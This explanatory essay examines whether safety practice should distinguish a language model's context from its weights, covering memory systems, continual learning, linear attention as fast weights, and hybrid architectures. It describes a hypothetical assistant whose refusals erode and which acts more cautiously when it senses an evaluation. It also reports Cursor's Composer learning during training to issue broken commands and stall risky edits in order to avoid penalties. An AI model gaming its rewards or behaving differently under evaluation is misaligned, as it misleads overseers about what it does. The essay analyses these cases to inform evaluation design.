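# Context, Weights and the Persistence of Influence in Language Models

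## Why safety practice separates context from weights

A language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next. Its weights and its context determine what it produces. The weights are billions of numbers set during training, which developers normally leave unchanged while the model is in use. They are commonly called slow weights because they change so rarely. The context is everything the model has received or produced in the current run and can still use, such as instructions, conversation, documents and retrieved notes.

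People who test and regulate language models treat a model with new weights as a new model that needs new tests, but they treat new context as ordinary use. Linear attention, an efficient form of the mechanism by which language models use their input, is mathematically equivalent to a small weight matrix that each new piece of input updates. If context can act as temporary weights, safety work may be wrong to classify influences by whether they are held in context or in weights. Whether it is wrong depends on the purpose of the distinction.

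### One false fact in three places

Suppose a user wrongly tells a coding assistant that `hmac.new()`, a Python standard library function used to authenticate messages, does not exist. How long the mistake lasts and whom it affects depend on whether it stays in the model's context or enters its weights.

In a chat, the sentence reaches the model as tokens, the words and word fragments into which software splits text. At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key that determines how strongly later tokens draw on it and a value that holds what they draw from it. A standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, stores these lists in a KV cache so that it need not recompute them for each new token. The investor Tunguz describes the cache as a running record of every earlier token, which grows in proportion to the context. According to Engram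 (2026), a company that sells trained memory for AI systems, a 70,000-word contract of about 400 kilobytes can take up more than 100 gigabytes in the cache.

While the sentence about `hmac.new()` remains in the record, the assistant can use it and will probably avoid the function. Researchers call this kind of change in behaviour, without a change to the weights, in-context learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* traces its first demonstration to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. The session ends when the user closes the chat, and the next one starts without the sentence.

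A mistake can outlast the conversation in which it arose, without any change to the weights, if the assistant saves it in a note. Many assistants have an external memory, which is text or vectors that software keeps outside the model and places in its context in later sessions. The best-known method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a store of documents and pastes the relevant passages into the context. Suppose the assistant wrongly notes "`hmac.new()` does not exist, use `hmac.digest()`". When the software loads the note next week, the model computes keys and values for its tokens, and the assistant avoids the function again.

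Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on further examples, puts the mistake in the weights instead of the context. If the examples include exchanges in which an assistant treats the function as missing, training adjusts the weights until the model tends to answer that way. Every session that runs on those weights then has this tendency, even if nobody mentions the function being missing.

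In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 generate ten long software-development conversations and then extract the lessons in them. One of these lessons was the false claim that `hmac.new()` does not exist. Their system turned each lesson into about twenty short exchanges and used these to fine-tune a small open model by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves an original weight matrix unchanged and adds a small trained correction, which is the product of two thin matrices.

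On 1,146 questions about the conversations, the model gave the expected answer 90.1% of the time with the full conversation in context, 80.4% with the lessons in the LoRA weights and no context, and 11.8% with neither. A fourth condition replaced the conversation with a summary about a sixth as long, as coding assistants do when a conversation outgrows the available space. After three rounds of this, the figure was 36.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the test questions and judged the answers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The expected answers came from the conversations, including any errors in them. The paper gives the claim about `hmac.new()` as an example of a fact to test, so a model that repeated that error from its context or its weights would have been marked correct.

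### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

Developers of large models usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate the frozen version and deploy it. What users do may shape a later version, but that version goes through the same steps. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) describes this sequence and explains why freezing the weights matters. A government AI safety institute tests a developer's model and reports on its capabilities and risks. The report is useful because the public then uses the same model that the institute tested.

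A model's behavior is a function *f*(*W*, *c*) of its weights *W* and its context *c*, leaving aside the randomness in how it picks words. An evaluation holds *W* fixed and records the model's output for a list of contexts. The results stay true as long as *W* stays the same, so another laboratory can repeat them and a regulator can rely on them months later. If *W* changes to *W*′, the results may no longer hold, even for the same contexts. If only the context changes, the evaluators may have no result for the new one, but their existing results are still true. This asymmetry is the best reason for treating the weights as the thing to certify.

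The essay uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate what happens without the freeze. CodeBot's weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them than the version that passed the tests. When it refuses a request, users explain, often truthfully, that they are professionals, and the updates gradually make it more willing to comply. It may also come to behave more cautiously when a query looks like part of an evaluation. These changes don't require an attacker, and after six months the evaluators' report no longer describes the weights in use.

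There are other reasons to freeze the weights. The training that makes a model refuse harmful requests acts on the same weights as all its other training, so continued learning could overwrite it. Transformer adds that malicious users could easily make a model racist if it updated on every piece of user feedback. Freezing the weights also saves money. A provider can serve millions of people from one set of weights, but as Tunguz observes, once a model updates on one person's prompts, the provider has to run a separate copy for that person, which takes more chips for the same number of people. Providers therefore probably froze the weights at least as much to save money as to make safety testing possible.

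In an essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes continual learning, in which a model keeps updating as it meets new observations, from retrieval and memory. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file, it looks up information in its context and its weights stay the same, whereas continual learning changes the weights. According to the essay, this difference matters for safety, partly because a document is easier to delete than a pattern in the weights. People who care mainly about capability make the same distinction. For example, Morris (2025), a co-founder of Engram, gave a talk titled *Stuffing Context is not Memory, Updating Weights is*.

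### The rival classification

CodeBot's eroding refusals complicate the distinction between context and weights. Suppose its weights never change, but after each argument over a refusal it saves a note that this user is a security professional whose requests about exploits are acceptable. The software loads the note into every later session. CodeBot's refusals to that user can then erode much as they do in the essay's scenario, but an evaluator who checks only for changes to the weights will find none.

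Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, had already drawn the boundary by persistence, defining memory as learning during deployment that lasts beyond a single session, whether through retrieval or fine-tuning. He argues that beliefs accumulated by either route may change what an assistant in effect aims at, so his argument does not depend on where they are stored. His concern is with agents that choose what to remember. He had not found such agents in use when he wrote, but he thinks existing memory systems would be enough to raise some of these problems once agents can direct them.

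The rival proposal generalises this by classifying a stored influence according to its persistence horizon, meaning how long it can still change behaviour, and who can reach it. The second criterion could mean who can create or alter the influence (write access) or whose sessions it can change (reach), and both need examining because they can differ. A private note that a user dictates affects only that user, but when an assistant summarises a stranger's web page into a note, the stranger gains some influence over sessions they will never see. No single author is known to have set out the whole proposal, and Herd supplies only the part about persistence.

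### What deployed assistants do now

The choice between the two classifications would hardly matter if every assistant in use had frozen weights and an empty memory. Most do have frozen weights, but many keep a memory. Dennis and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that "production assistants overwhelmingly leave user weights frozen" and rely on context-based memory. They make the claim in passing, without a survey, in a paper that recommends the opposite design, but other accounts agree with it. Li, in *User as Engram*, writes that most personalisation keeps facts about a user outside the weights, in a memory file or a retrieval index. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, reports that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback. In November 2026, Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* still called text memory "the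 main way today's agents accumulate knowledge".

Some of these sources develop or sell trained memory, so they have a reason to present everyone else as lacking it. ChatGPT's behaviour gives more independent evidence. In the comments under Herd's essay, the writer Gwern considered whether the personalisation OpenAI introduced in spring 2025 involved fine-tuning for each user. People who had probed the system found that it recalled a given detail from an earlier session either fully or not at all, and that it drew on only a few sessions at a time. Retrieval produces that pattern because a passage is either in the context or absent from it, whereas fine-tuning should produce blurred recall of everything recent. The observation is old for this field, but the later accounts don't contradict it.

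This may not change. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* presents the argument that larger context windows, better retrieval and more capable base models may together be enough for any practical purpose. In that case, assistants would keep accumulating influences for years, and a safety rule triggered only by weight changes would miss all of them.

The clearest existing exception is Tab, a model from the code editor company Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how acceptances and rejections are used to update the model's weights. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average. This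 is positive exactly when *p* exceeds 0.25, so training pushes the model to make a suggestion only above that level. Rolling out a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of evaluations and deploys the result, as often as every five hours. This contradicts the Oxford essay's general statement that deployed models do not learn from user interaction, but not its narrower statement that continual learning had yet to arrive at scale for frontier models. The lifecycle still exists, since each version of Composer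 stays frozen while people use it and is evaluated before release. But that evaluation may describe the product for only a few hours, and an outside institute that needs weeks for its tests could not keep up. The evaluations Cursor describes check for significant regressions, and the one it names, CursorBench, is its own.

Users' interactions with Composer can therefore change the tool for everyone else, sometimes in unintended ways. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this spared it a penalty. At another point it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward scheme did not punish it for code it had not written. The company caught the second habit through monitoring and corrected both. In both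 cases a commercial product drifted through use, the general kind of change that the Oxford essay described only hypothetically, with CodeBot. Neither case involved a safety behaviour such as refusal.

Smaller companies offer to retrain models for individual customers. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory automatically retrains its clients' open models on feedback from their work, and names Nvidia and the legal AI company Harvey among those clients. Engram announced in June 2026 that it was testing its trained memories within Microsoft 365. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes work further from deployment, a November 2026 preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself. Its best edit raised accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, each session started from the original weights,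 so the edits did not accumulate, and nobody had replicated the result.

One recent design doesn't fit neatly under either context or weights. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes a company whose models continuously learn how an organisation works, including what its employees know but have never written down, and use this to refine prompts before they reach a large model from another developer. The large model can remain frozen throughout, because it receives what the smaller models have learned as context. An institute that certified only the large model would therefore not test the part of the system that keeps learning.

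## How linear attention turns context into a temporary weight matrix

In the designs described so far, any influence could be identified as being in either the context or the weights. In a model with linear attention, that classification depends on how the arithmetic is written. A linear-attention layer can compute its output from a list of the tokens it has received, or it can get the same output by multiplying its input by a matrix built from those tokens.

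### From a list of tokens to a matrix

Earlier tokens affect the current one through attention. For each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It scores an earlier token by taking the dot product of the current token's query and the earlier token's key, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The higher the score, the more of the earlier token's value goes into the output.

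A standard transformer passes the scores through a function called the softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The resulting weights are positive, add up to one and strongly favour the highest scores. Without the softmax, the raw scores serve as the weights. For a query *q* and *t* tokens with keys *k*₁ to *k*ₜ and values *v*₁ to *v*ₜ, the output is

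*y* = *v*₁(*k*₁·*q*) + *v*₂(*k*₂·*q*) + … + *v*ₜ(*k*ₜ·*q*).

Each dot product *k*ᵢ·*q* is also a matrix product, *k*ᵢᵀ*q*, where the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. In a chain of matrix products the brackets can go anywhere, so *v*ᵢ(*k*ᵢᵀ*q*) equals (*v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ)*q*. The new bracket holds an outer product, a table in which each entry of the value multiplies each entry of the key. Every term now ends in the same *q*, which can therefore move outside the sum:

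*y* = (*v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + … + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) *q* = *S*ₜ*q*.

The matrix *S*ₜ does not depend on the query, so the layer can build it in advance. It starts as a table of zeros, and each new token adds one outer product:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ.

After that addition, the layer no longer needs the token's key and value. It multiplies the query by *S* just as an ordinary layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, except that *S* comes from the tokens of the current context rather than from training.

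The regrouping greatly reduces computation. Softmax attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. With *S*, each token takes the same amount of work however many came before it, and the memory stays the same size. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) reported in *Transformers are RNNs* that they generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster.

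Raw dot products are awkward weights because they can be negative and don't add up to one. Katharopoulos and colleagues made every score positive by applying a function φ, called a feature map, to each key and query before taking their dot product. Their φ replaces each entry *x* with *x* + 1 if *x* is positive and with e^*x* otherwise. The sum becomes *S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜφ(*k*ₜ)ᵀ, and the layer multiplies it by φ(*q*).

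The feature map φ also sets the width of the matrix, which has one column for each feature. For example, a map that multiplies the entries of a key in pairs turns 64 entries into 4,096 features. To reproduce the softmax exactly, φ would need infinitely many features, so the regrouping doesn't carry over directly to standard transformers.

Katharopoulos and colleagues used a normaliser to make the attention weights add up to one. The layer keeps a running sum *z*ₜ = *z*ₜ₋₁ + φ(*k*ₜ) and divides each output by *z*ₜ·φ(*q*), so the output is a weighted average of the values instead of a weighted sum. The divisor is a single number, so it changes the output's size but not its direction. Irie and Gershman (2025) report in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that later designs showed the normaliser is unnecessary in practice.

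### Adding a pair and replacing one

For example, suppose the first token has key (1, 0) and value (2, 0), and the second has key (0, 1) and value (0, 3). The first outer product has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and the second has rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). Their sum, *S*, has rows (2, 0) and (0, 3).

Suppose the query is (1, 0). Its scores with the two keys in the list are 1 and 0, so the output is 1 × (2, 0) + 0 × (0, 3) = (2, 0). Multiplying the matrix by the query gives the same output, since the first row gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2 and the second gives 0 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 0.

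Suppose the key (1, 0) stands for `hmac.new()` and the value (2, 0) for the user's false claim that it doesn't exist. Later the user corrects the mistake, and the layer receives a third pair with the same key, (1, 0), and a new value, (0, 1). The additive rule adds the new outer product to the old ones. The query (1, 0) then returns (2, 1), a blend of the false claim and the correction. With the normaliser, it returns the average of the two values, (1, 0.5).

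Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, proposed replacing the additive rule with the delta rule, an error-correcting method that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The layer first looks up the value that the matrix currently returns for the new key, *Sk*. It then subtracts this from the new value and writes only a fraction β of the difference, called the step size:

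*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + β(*v*ₜ − *S*ₜ₋₁*k*ₜ)*k*ₜᵀ.

In the example, the layer retrieves (2, 0), so the difference is (0, 1) − (2, 0) = (−2, 1). With a step size of 1, the query (1, 0) then returns only the new value, (0, 1). The value stored under the other key doesn't change.

| State of the matrix | Rows of *S* | Query (1, 0) returns | Query (0, 1) returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the third pair | (2, 0) and (0, 3) | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
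| After the additive rule | (2, 0) and (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (0, 3) |
| After the delta rule, step size 1 | (0, 0) and (1, 3) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| After the delta rule, step size ½ | (1, 0) and (0.5, 3) | (1, 0.5) | (0, 3) |

The replacement is complete only if the step size is 1, the key has length 1 and both statements produce the same key. In a real model, the user's claim and the correction use different words in different positions, so their keys may only partly match, and some of the false claim can remain in the matrix.

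With the delta rule, the layer is no longer exactly equivalent to attention without the softmax, which would return (2, 1) from the original list of three pairs instead of (0, 1). The layer still has a matrix of temporary weights, but one can't recover its output by simply scoring the stored keys and summing the original values. Most of the recent large models described below use some form of the delta rule.

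Both rules resemble the way developers train ordinary weights. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that most reduces an error. If the error for one pair is half the squared distance between *v* and *Sk*, a single step of gradient descent is exactly the delta rule, with β as the learning rate. The additive rule can also be read as gradient descent. Irie and Gershman describe a construction, published by von Oswald and colleagues in 2023, in which a linear-attention layer carries out a step of gradient descent on examples in its context. In the table's first row, *S* is the weight matrix that a linear model would reach from zero in one step, at a learning rate of 1, on two training examples, (1, 0) with the answer (2, 0) and (0, 1) with the answer (0, 3). Designers of test-time training build on this idea by having a model run an explicit optimiser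 while it is in use.

### How much the matrix can hold

In the example, the first two pairs do not interfere with each other because their keys are at right angles and have a dot product of zero. In two dimensions, no third key can be at right angles to both. Suppose the layer instead adds a pair with key (0.6, 0.8) and value (0, 5) to the first two. The query (1, 0), which used to return (2, 0), now returns (2, 3). Querying with the new pair's own key returns (1.2, 7.4), far from the stored (0, 5).

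Schlag and colleagues derived a general limit from this. If φ produces *d* features, at most *d* keys can be at right angles, so the layer must make errors when it retrieves associations from a matrix that holds more than *d* of them. A KV cache avoids this limit because it gives every token its own entry, but the extra room is useful only if the layer can pick out single entries. Irie and Gershman point out that without the softmax, even an endlessly growing cache is no more powerful than the matrix.

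To test the limit, Schlag and colleagues trained small models to read between 20 and 600 random key–value pairs and then give the value for one of the keys. The original form of linear attention, with 64 features, began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Their own feature map, tested with 128, 256 and 384 features, failed as the number of pairs approached the number of features. Softmax attention did best, though it too had trouble learning the task fully with more than 500 pairs.

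In another test, the same key could appear several times with different values, and the model had to return the latest one. The sequences had 40 pairs but only 20 distinct keys, well within the matrix's capacity. The delta rule learned the task, but the additive rule failed. The additive rule has no way to remove an outdated value, so more capacity would not have helped it.

The same difference appeared in ordinary text. Schlag and colleagues trained models of about 40 and 90 million parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. The smaller models processed 256 words at a time with only 16 features per matrix, and the larger ones processed 384 words with 32 features.

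| Model | Perplexity, 40 million parameters | Perplexity, 90 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with softmax | 34.1 | 29.6 |
| Linear attention, additive rule | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| Linear attention, delta rule | 35.5 | 31.5 |

When the matrix carried over from one stretch of text to the next instead of starting afresh, the additive model failed, with a perplexity above 260, while the delta model reached 29.4. Transformer-XL, a softmax model that stores its internal results from earlier stretches, scored 65.5 with a memory of the same size. It needed about sixteen times as much memory to do better than the delta model.

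These models are tiny by present standards, and their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the limit follows from geometry and still applies. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes test models patterned on Qwen3.5, a recent model family from the Chinese developer Qwen, in which keys and values have 128 entries each. Layers usually run several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, and each head in these models has a 128-by-128 matrix. The matrix holds 16,384 numbers, as many as a KV cache with keys and values of this size would hold after 64 tokens.

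Such a model can still retain information after 128 tokens. It has many heads in many layers, each of which can store something different, and training can teach it to write little for unimportant tokens. Keys that are almost at right angles to each other also cause only small errors. But the matrix cannot hold an exact copy of an arbitrary long document, and the designers of large models have had to compensate for this limit.

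### Slow weights that program fast ones

Katharopoulos and colleagues, who were interested in speed, called *S* an "attention memory". The idea that it is a set of weights has a longer history. According to Irie and Gershman, von der Malsburg proposed in 1981 that a network's effective weights could be the product of slow and fast components, and Hinton and Plaut added the two components together in 1987. In Hinton and Plaut's network, the same training procedure changed both sets of weights, but at different speeds.

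Schmidhuber's design of the early 1990s had two networks. The slow network, trained by gradient descent, reads the input and generates changes to the weights of the fast one. Producing a whole weight matrix at every step would take an impractically large network, so one of his solutions was to have the slow network produce two short vectors and add their outer product to the fast weights. Treating these vectors as the value and the key, and multiplying the matrix by a separate query, gives linear attention without the normaliser. Earlier networks, such as Kohonen's of 1972, also used outer products to store associations, but their designers chose the associations in advance.

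In 2016, Ba and colleagues worked out the same algebra for a special case, a recurrent network whose internal state served as both key and value, and related it to attention. Katharopoulos and colleagues then derived the form that transformers can use, and in 2021 Schlag and colleagues identified it with the fast weights of the 1990s. Schmidhuber co-wrote the 2021 paper, and Irie co-wrote both that paper and the 2025 account, so this history comes largely from people who are part of it. However, the algebra can be checked without relying on the history, and others have adopted the interpretation. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) introduces the model's linear-attention layers by describing linear attention as a fast-weight memory.

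In a current model, the slow network consists of the trained matrices that turn each token into a key, value and query. In models with a delta rule, additional slow weights compute the step size. Training therefore determines how the layer responds to a given input, including how strongly it writes, and the text supplies the content. Schlag and colleagues observe that, above the first layer, each token's input already carries information about the preceding context. An early sentence can thus affect how a later one enters the matrix, by changing the keys, values and step sizes that the model computes for it.

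After a small number of tokens, the matrix *S* is a product of two thin matrices, like the LoRA corrections that Dennis and colleagues used to store their lessons. In *S*, the values are the columns of one thin matrix and the keys are the rows of the other. LoRA corrections come from training and remain available in later sessions, whereas a linear-attention layer builds *S* in a single pass over the text and normally uses it only for that text.

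If two people use the same model at once, both conversations run on the same slow weights, but each has its own fast-weight matrices. These start at zero, and the software discards them when it no longer needs the sequence. The mathematics does not require either step. Schlag and colleagues carried the matrix from one stretch of text to the next by leaving out the reset.

Commercial providers also save such matrices to cut costs. Many requests begin with the same text, such as an assistant's standing instructions. With prefix caching, the provider processes that text once and reuses the result. Kimi (2026) says in its announcement of Kimi K3 that the model's form of linear attention made conventional prefix caching difficult, and that it wrote an implementation for vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

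A likely reason for the difficulty is that software can cut off a KV cache after any token, whereas a matrix merges its tokens. *TokenGate* (2026) notes that single tokens can't be removed from the matrix. The provider therefore has to save the whole matrix where the shared text ends. Many people's requests can then start from that saved matrix. As long as each request continues from its own copy, what one person writes doesn't reach the others.

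### Linear attention in current models

Few large models rely on linear attention alone. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), the technical report on the Ring-linear models, explains that linear attention performs about as well as softmax attention on most tasks but is worse at retrieving specific items from the context. The usual solution is a hybrid model, which uses linear attention in most layers and softmax attention with a KV cache in the rest.

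Ring-linear's designers compared different mixtures and chose seven linear layers per softmax layer for the larger model and four for the smaller one. Most later designs are close to three to one. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) lists the layers of several Qwen and Kimi models, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives those of Kimi K3 from its published configuration. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports the same three-to-one ratio for an 80-billion-parameter model.

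| Model | Linear-attention layers | Softmax layers | Softmax share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-flash-linear-2.0 | 7 per group | 1 per group | 12.5% |
| Ring-mini-linear-2.0 | 4 per group | 1 per group | 20% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 20 | 7 | 26% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 48 | 16 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36 | 12 | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 24 | 26% |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base | 3 per group | 1 per group | 25% |

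*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* finds a median softmax share of one quarter among seven 2026 models whose developers have published the architecture. The figures don't show what closed models such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT 5.6 Sol use, and Kimi acknowledges that both are stronger overall than its K3. But K3 uses linear attention, has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts up to a million tokens, so the method is no longer confined to small experiments.

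The current models have refined the delta rule. Qwen's use Gated DeltaNet, which scales keys to length 1 and shrinks the whole matrix a little at each token, so that old contents fade. Kimi's use Kimi Delta Attention, which Zhang, You and colleagues introduced in *Kimi Linear* (2025). With this method, different parts of the matrix can fade at different rates (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). The AliceAI team compared the two in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters and found that Kimi's version improved results in mathematics by about 2 to 6 percentage points. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) gives the layer separate controls for how much it erases and how much it writes.

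Developers adopted linear attention to save memory and time, and it may not reduce quality. The Qwen Team trained three versions of a model with 25 billion parameters on 480 billion tokens. The version with softmax attention in every layer averaged 49.9% on nine benchmarks. The second kept full attention in every fourth layer, limited the others to a window of 128 tokens, and averaged 51.2%. The third used Gated DeltaNet in those other layers and averaged 53.8%, beating the all-softmax version on every benchmark except one for programming. The team ran these tests itself and cautions that they don't isolate which component caused each improvement. Zhang and colleagues likewise claim that their hybrid outperforms full attention in fair comparisons.

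All these hybrids store part of the context in fast weights and part in a KV cache. The cache is still large. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* puts the cache for K3's 24 softmax layers at 22.9 gibibytes for a million tokens, whereas the matrices in the other 69 layers don't grow with the text. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the Qwen Team later replaced the full-attention layers with sparse attention, which selects blocks of earlier tokens and applies softmax attention to those.

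*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that when a hybrid model retrieves an item from its context, the linear-attention layers first build the query that a softmax layer then uses to search its cache. A sentence such as the false claim about `hmac.new()` could therefore affect an answer both as an entry that the softmax layer finds and through the matrices that help determine the query.

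## How far the equivalence extends to other architectures

A linear-attention layer can replace its list of tokens with a matrix because it only multiplies and adds. Softmax attention also takes the exponential of each score, which prevents this replacement. The hybrid models from Qwen, Kimi and others all keep some softmax layers, so the matrix accounts for only part of the effect of context in them. For softmax layers, researchers have proved a weaker equivalence, in which context corresponds to a change in the slow weights that is exact for only one token at a time.

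### Why softmax attention needs the whole list

In a layer whose keys, values and queries are single numbers, three tokens might have keys 0, 1 and 2. Their values might be 5, 2 and 0 in one context and 0, 0 and 1 in another. Without the softmax, the layer multiplies each value by its key and by the query *q*, then adds up the results. This gives 2*q* in both contexts, so the layer can discard the tokens and keep the number 2, but no query will produce different outputs for the two contexts.

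With the softmax, the tokens receive weights in the proportions 1, e^*q* and e^(2*q*). The output is (5 + 2e^*q*) / (1 + e^*q* + e^(2*q*)) in the first context and e^(2*q*) / (1 + e^*q* + e^(2*q*)) in the second. At *q* = 0 these are 7/3 and 1/3. The numerator is a polynomial in e^*q* whose coefficients are the three values, and two different polynomials can't be equal for every *q*. An exact summary must therefore preserve all three values. For a thousand tokens with different keys, it must preserve a thousand values. A matrix of fixed size and precision can't hold them all once the context is long enough.

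Writing the exponential as a series shows why an exact feature map would need infinitely many features:

e^(*k*·*q*) = 1 + *k*·*q* + (*k*·*q*)²/2 + (*k*·*q*)³/6 + …

The term *k*·*q* needs the entries of the key as features, the squared term needs products of two entries, the cubed term needs products of three, and the series never ends. A designer can stop after a few terms, but the matrix then only approximates the softmax. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) therefore describes softmax attention as writing outer products to a memory that software cannot build and store.

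Researchers have known about this limit for a decade. *A Cheap Linear Attention Mechanism with Fast Lookups and Fixed-Size Representations* (2016) pointed out that softmax attention requires storing all of a document's hidden states. *LoLA* (2025) compares the KV cache to a look-up table that can add new key-value pairs without losing old ones.

According to *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), recurrent networks, state-space models such as Mamba, linear attention and recent forms of test-time training also keep a state of fixed size.

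A developer can't convert a finished softmax model by algebra alone, either. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) describes a way to turn one into a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers through further training. The new layers can reuse the old model's key, value and query matrices, but they also have parameters that the old model lacked. An exact conversion would determine those parameters. Here the developer has to set them, and the hybrid's initial perplexity depends heavily on the values chosen.

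### A weight change that fits one token

In a transformer, each attention layer passes its output to a feed-forward network, which uses slow weights to process each token separately. Together they form a block, and a model is a stack of many blocks. Within a block, context can affect the feed-forward network only through the attention layer's output. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) used this fact in *Learning without training* to prove that a small change to the network's first weight matrix can reproduce the effect of context on a token.

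Let *W* be that matrix, *a* its input for some token without the context, and *a*_C its input with the context. To get the same result without the context, one needs a change Δ*W* for which (*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *Wa*_C. This means that Δ*W* times *a* must equal *W*(*a*_C − *a*). One solution is

Δ*W* = *W*(*a*_C − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²,

where ‖*a*‖² is the dot product of *a* with itself. When Δ*W* multiplies *a*, the product *a*ᵀ*a* cancels the divisor and leaves *W*(*a*_C − *a*). The formula works whenever *a* is not zero. It gives a single outer product, or rank-1 matrix, the same kind of matrix that one token adds to *S* in linear attention.

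For example, let *W* have rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and suppose the context changes the input from *a* = (1, 0) to *a*_C = (1, 1). The difference is (0, 1), which *W* turns into (0, 2). The outer product of (0, 2) with *a* has rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Dividing by the squared length of *a*, which is 1, leaves it unchanged and gives Δ*W*. With the context, the original matrix turns (1, 1) into (1, 2). Without the context, the patched matrix *W* + Δ*W*, which has rows (1, 0) and (2, 2), turns (1, 0) into the same output.

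For the input (0, 1), the patched matrix returns (0, 2), just as the original matrix does, because Δ*W* has no effect on inputs at right angles to *a*. Suppose the context would have changed this second input to (1, 1) too. The correct output would then be (1, 2), so the patched matrix's output is incorrect.

Many other changes to *W* would also give the right output for *a*. Dherin and colleagues choose the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. Adding a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 2) instead would still turn (1, 0) into (1, 2), but it would change the output for (0, 1) from (0, 2) to (0, 4). Reproducing the context's effect on one token therefore doesn't determine how the change affects other inputs.

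Even with the formula, the model must still read the context, because the formula contains *a*_C, which the attention layer computes from the context. Dherin and colleagues call the weight change implicit because the hardware never changes the weights. The model's calculation gives the same result as a calculation with different weights would.

Real transformers need a second correction. The attention layer's output also bypasses the feed-forward network and is added directly to the block's result, so removing the context leaves a gap of *a*_C − *a*. Dherin and colleagues add this difference to the network's final bias, a list of numbers added to its output. With both corrections in every block, the equivalence holds for the whole stack of blocks. They tested this on a ten-layer transformer trained to infer linear rules from examples, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a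 million.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the text and to a more accurate model of the standard block. Each position requires its own change to the weights. The tests also used small transformers and linear rules, and covered one step of generation.

The proof assumes very little about the attention layer, so it also applies to recurrent networks and state-space models, and even to an untrained network with random weights. The existence of such a weight change is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything from its context.

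With linear attention, this change to the feed-forward weights still depends on the token. The difference *a*_C − *a* equals *Sq*, where *S* is the matrix built from the removed tokens, so Δ*W* = *WSqaᵀ* / ‖*a*‖². The attention layer can reuse *S* for every query, but Δ*W* differs for each token because *q* and *a* change. Dherin and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues proved in 2024 that standard linear-attention transformers can't absorb context exactly into their existing attention weights. Chen and colleagues added bias terms to the attention layers to hold the context.

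### Gemma, Llama and the cost of recomputing

The original proof puts its second correction in a final bias, which two families of open models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, lack. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) identifies other parameters that can absorb the correction. In Llama-style models, a rank-1 change to the feed-forward network's output matrix is enough. Gemma needs rank-1 changes to two input matrices and a change to the trained numbers that scale each entry of the network's output.

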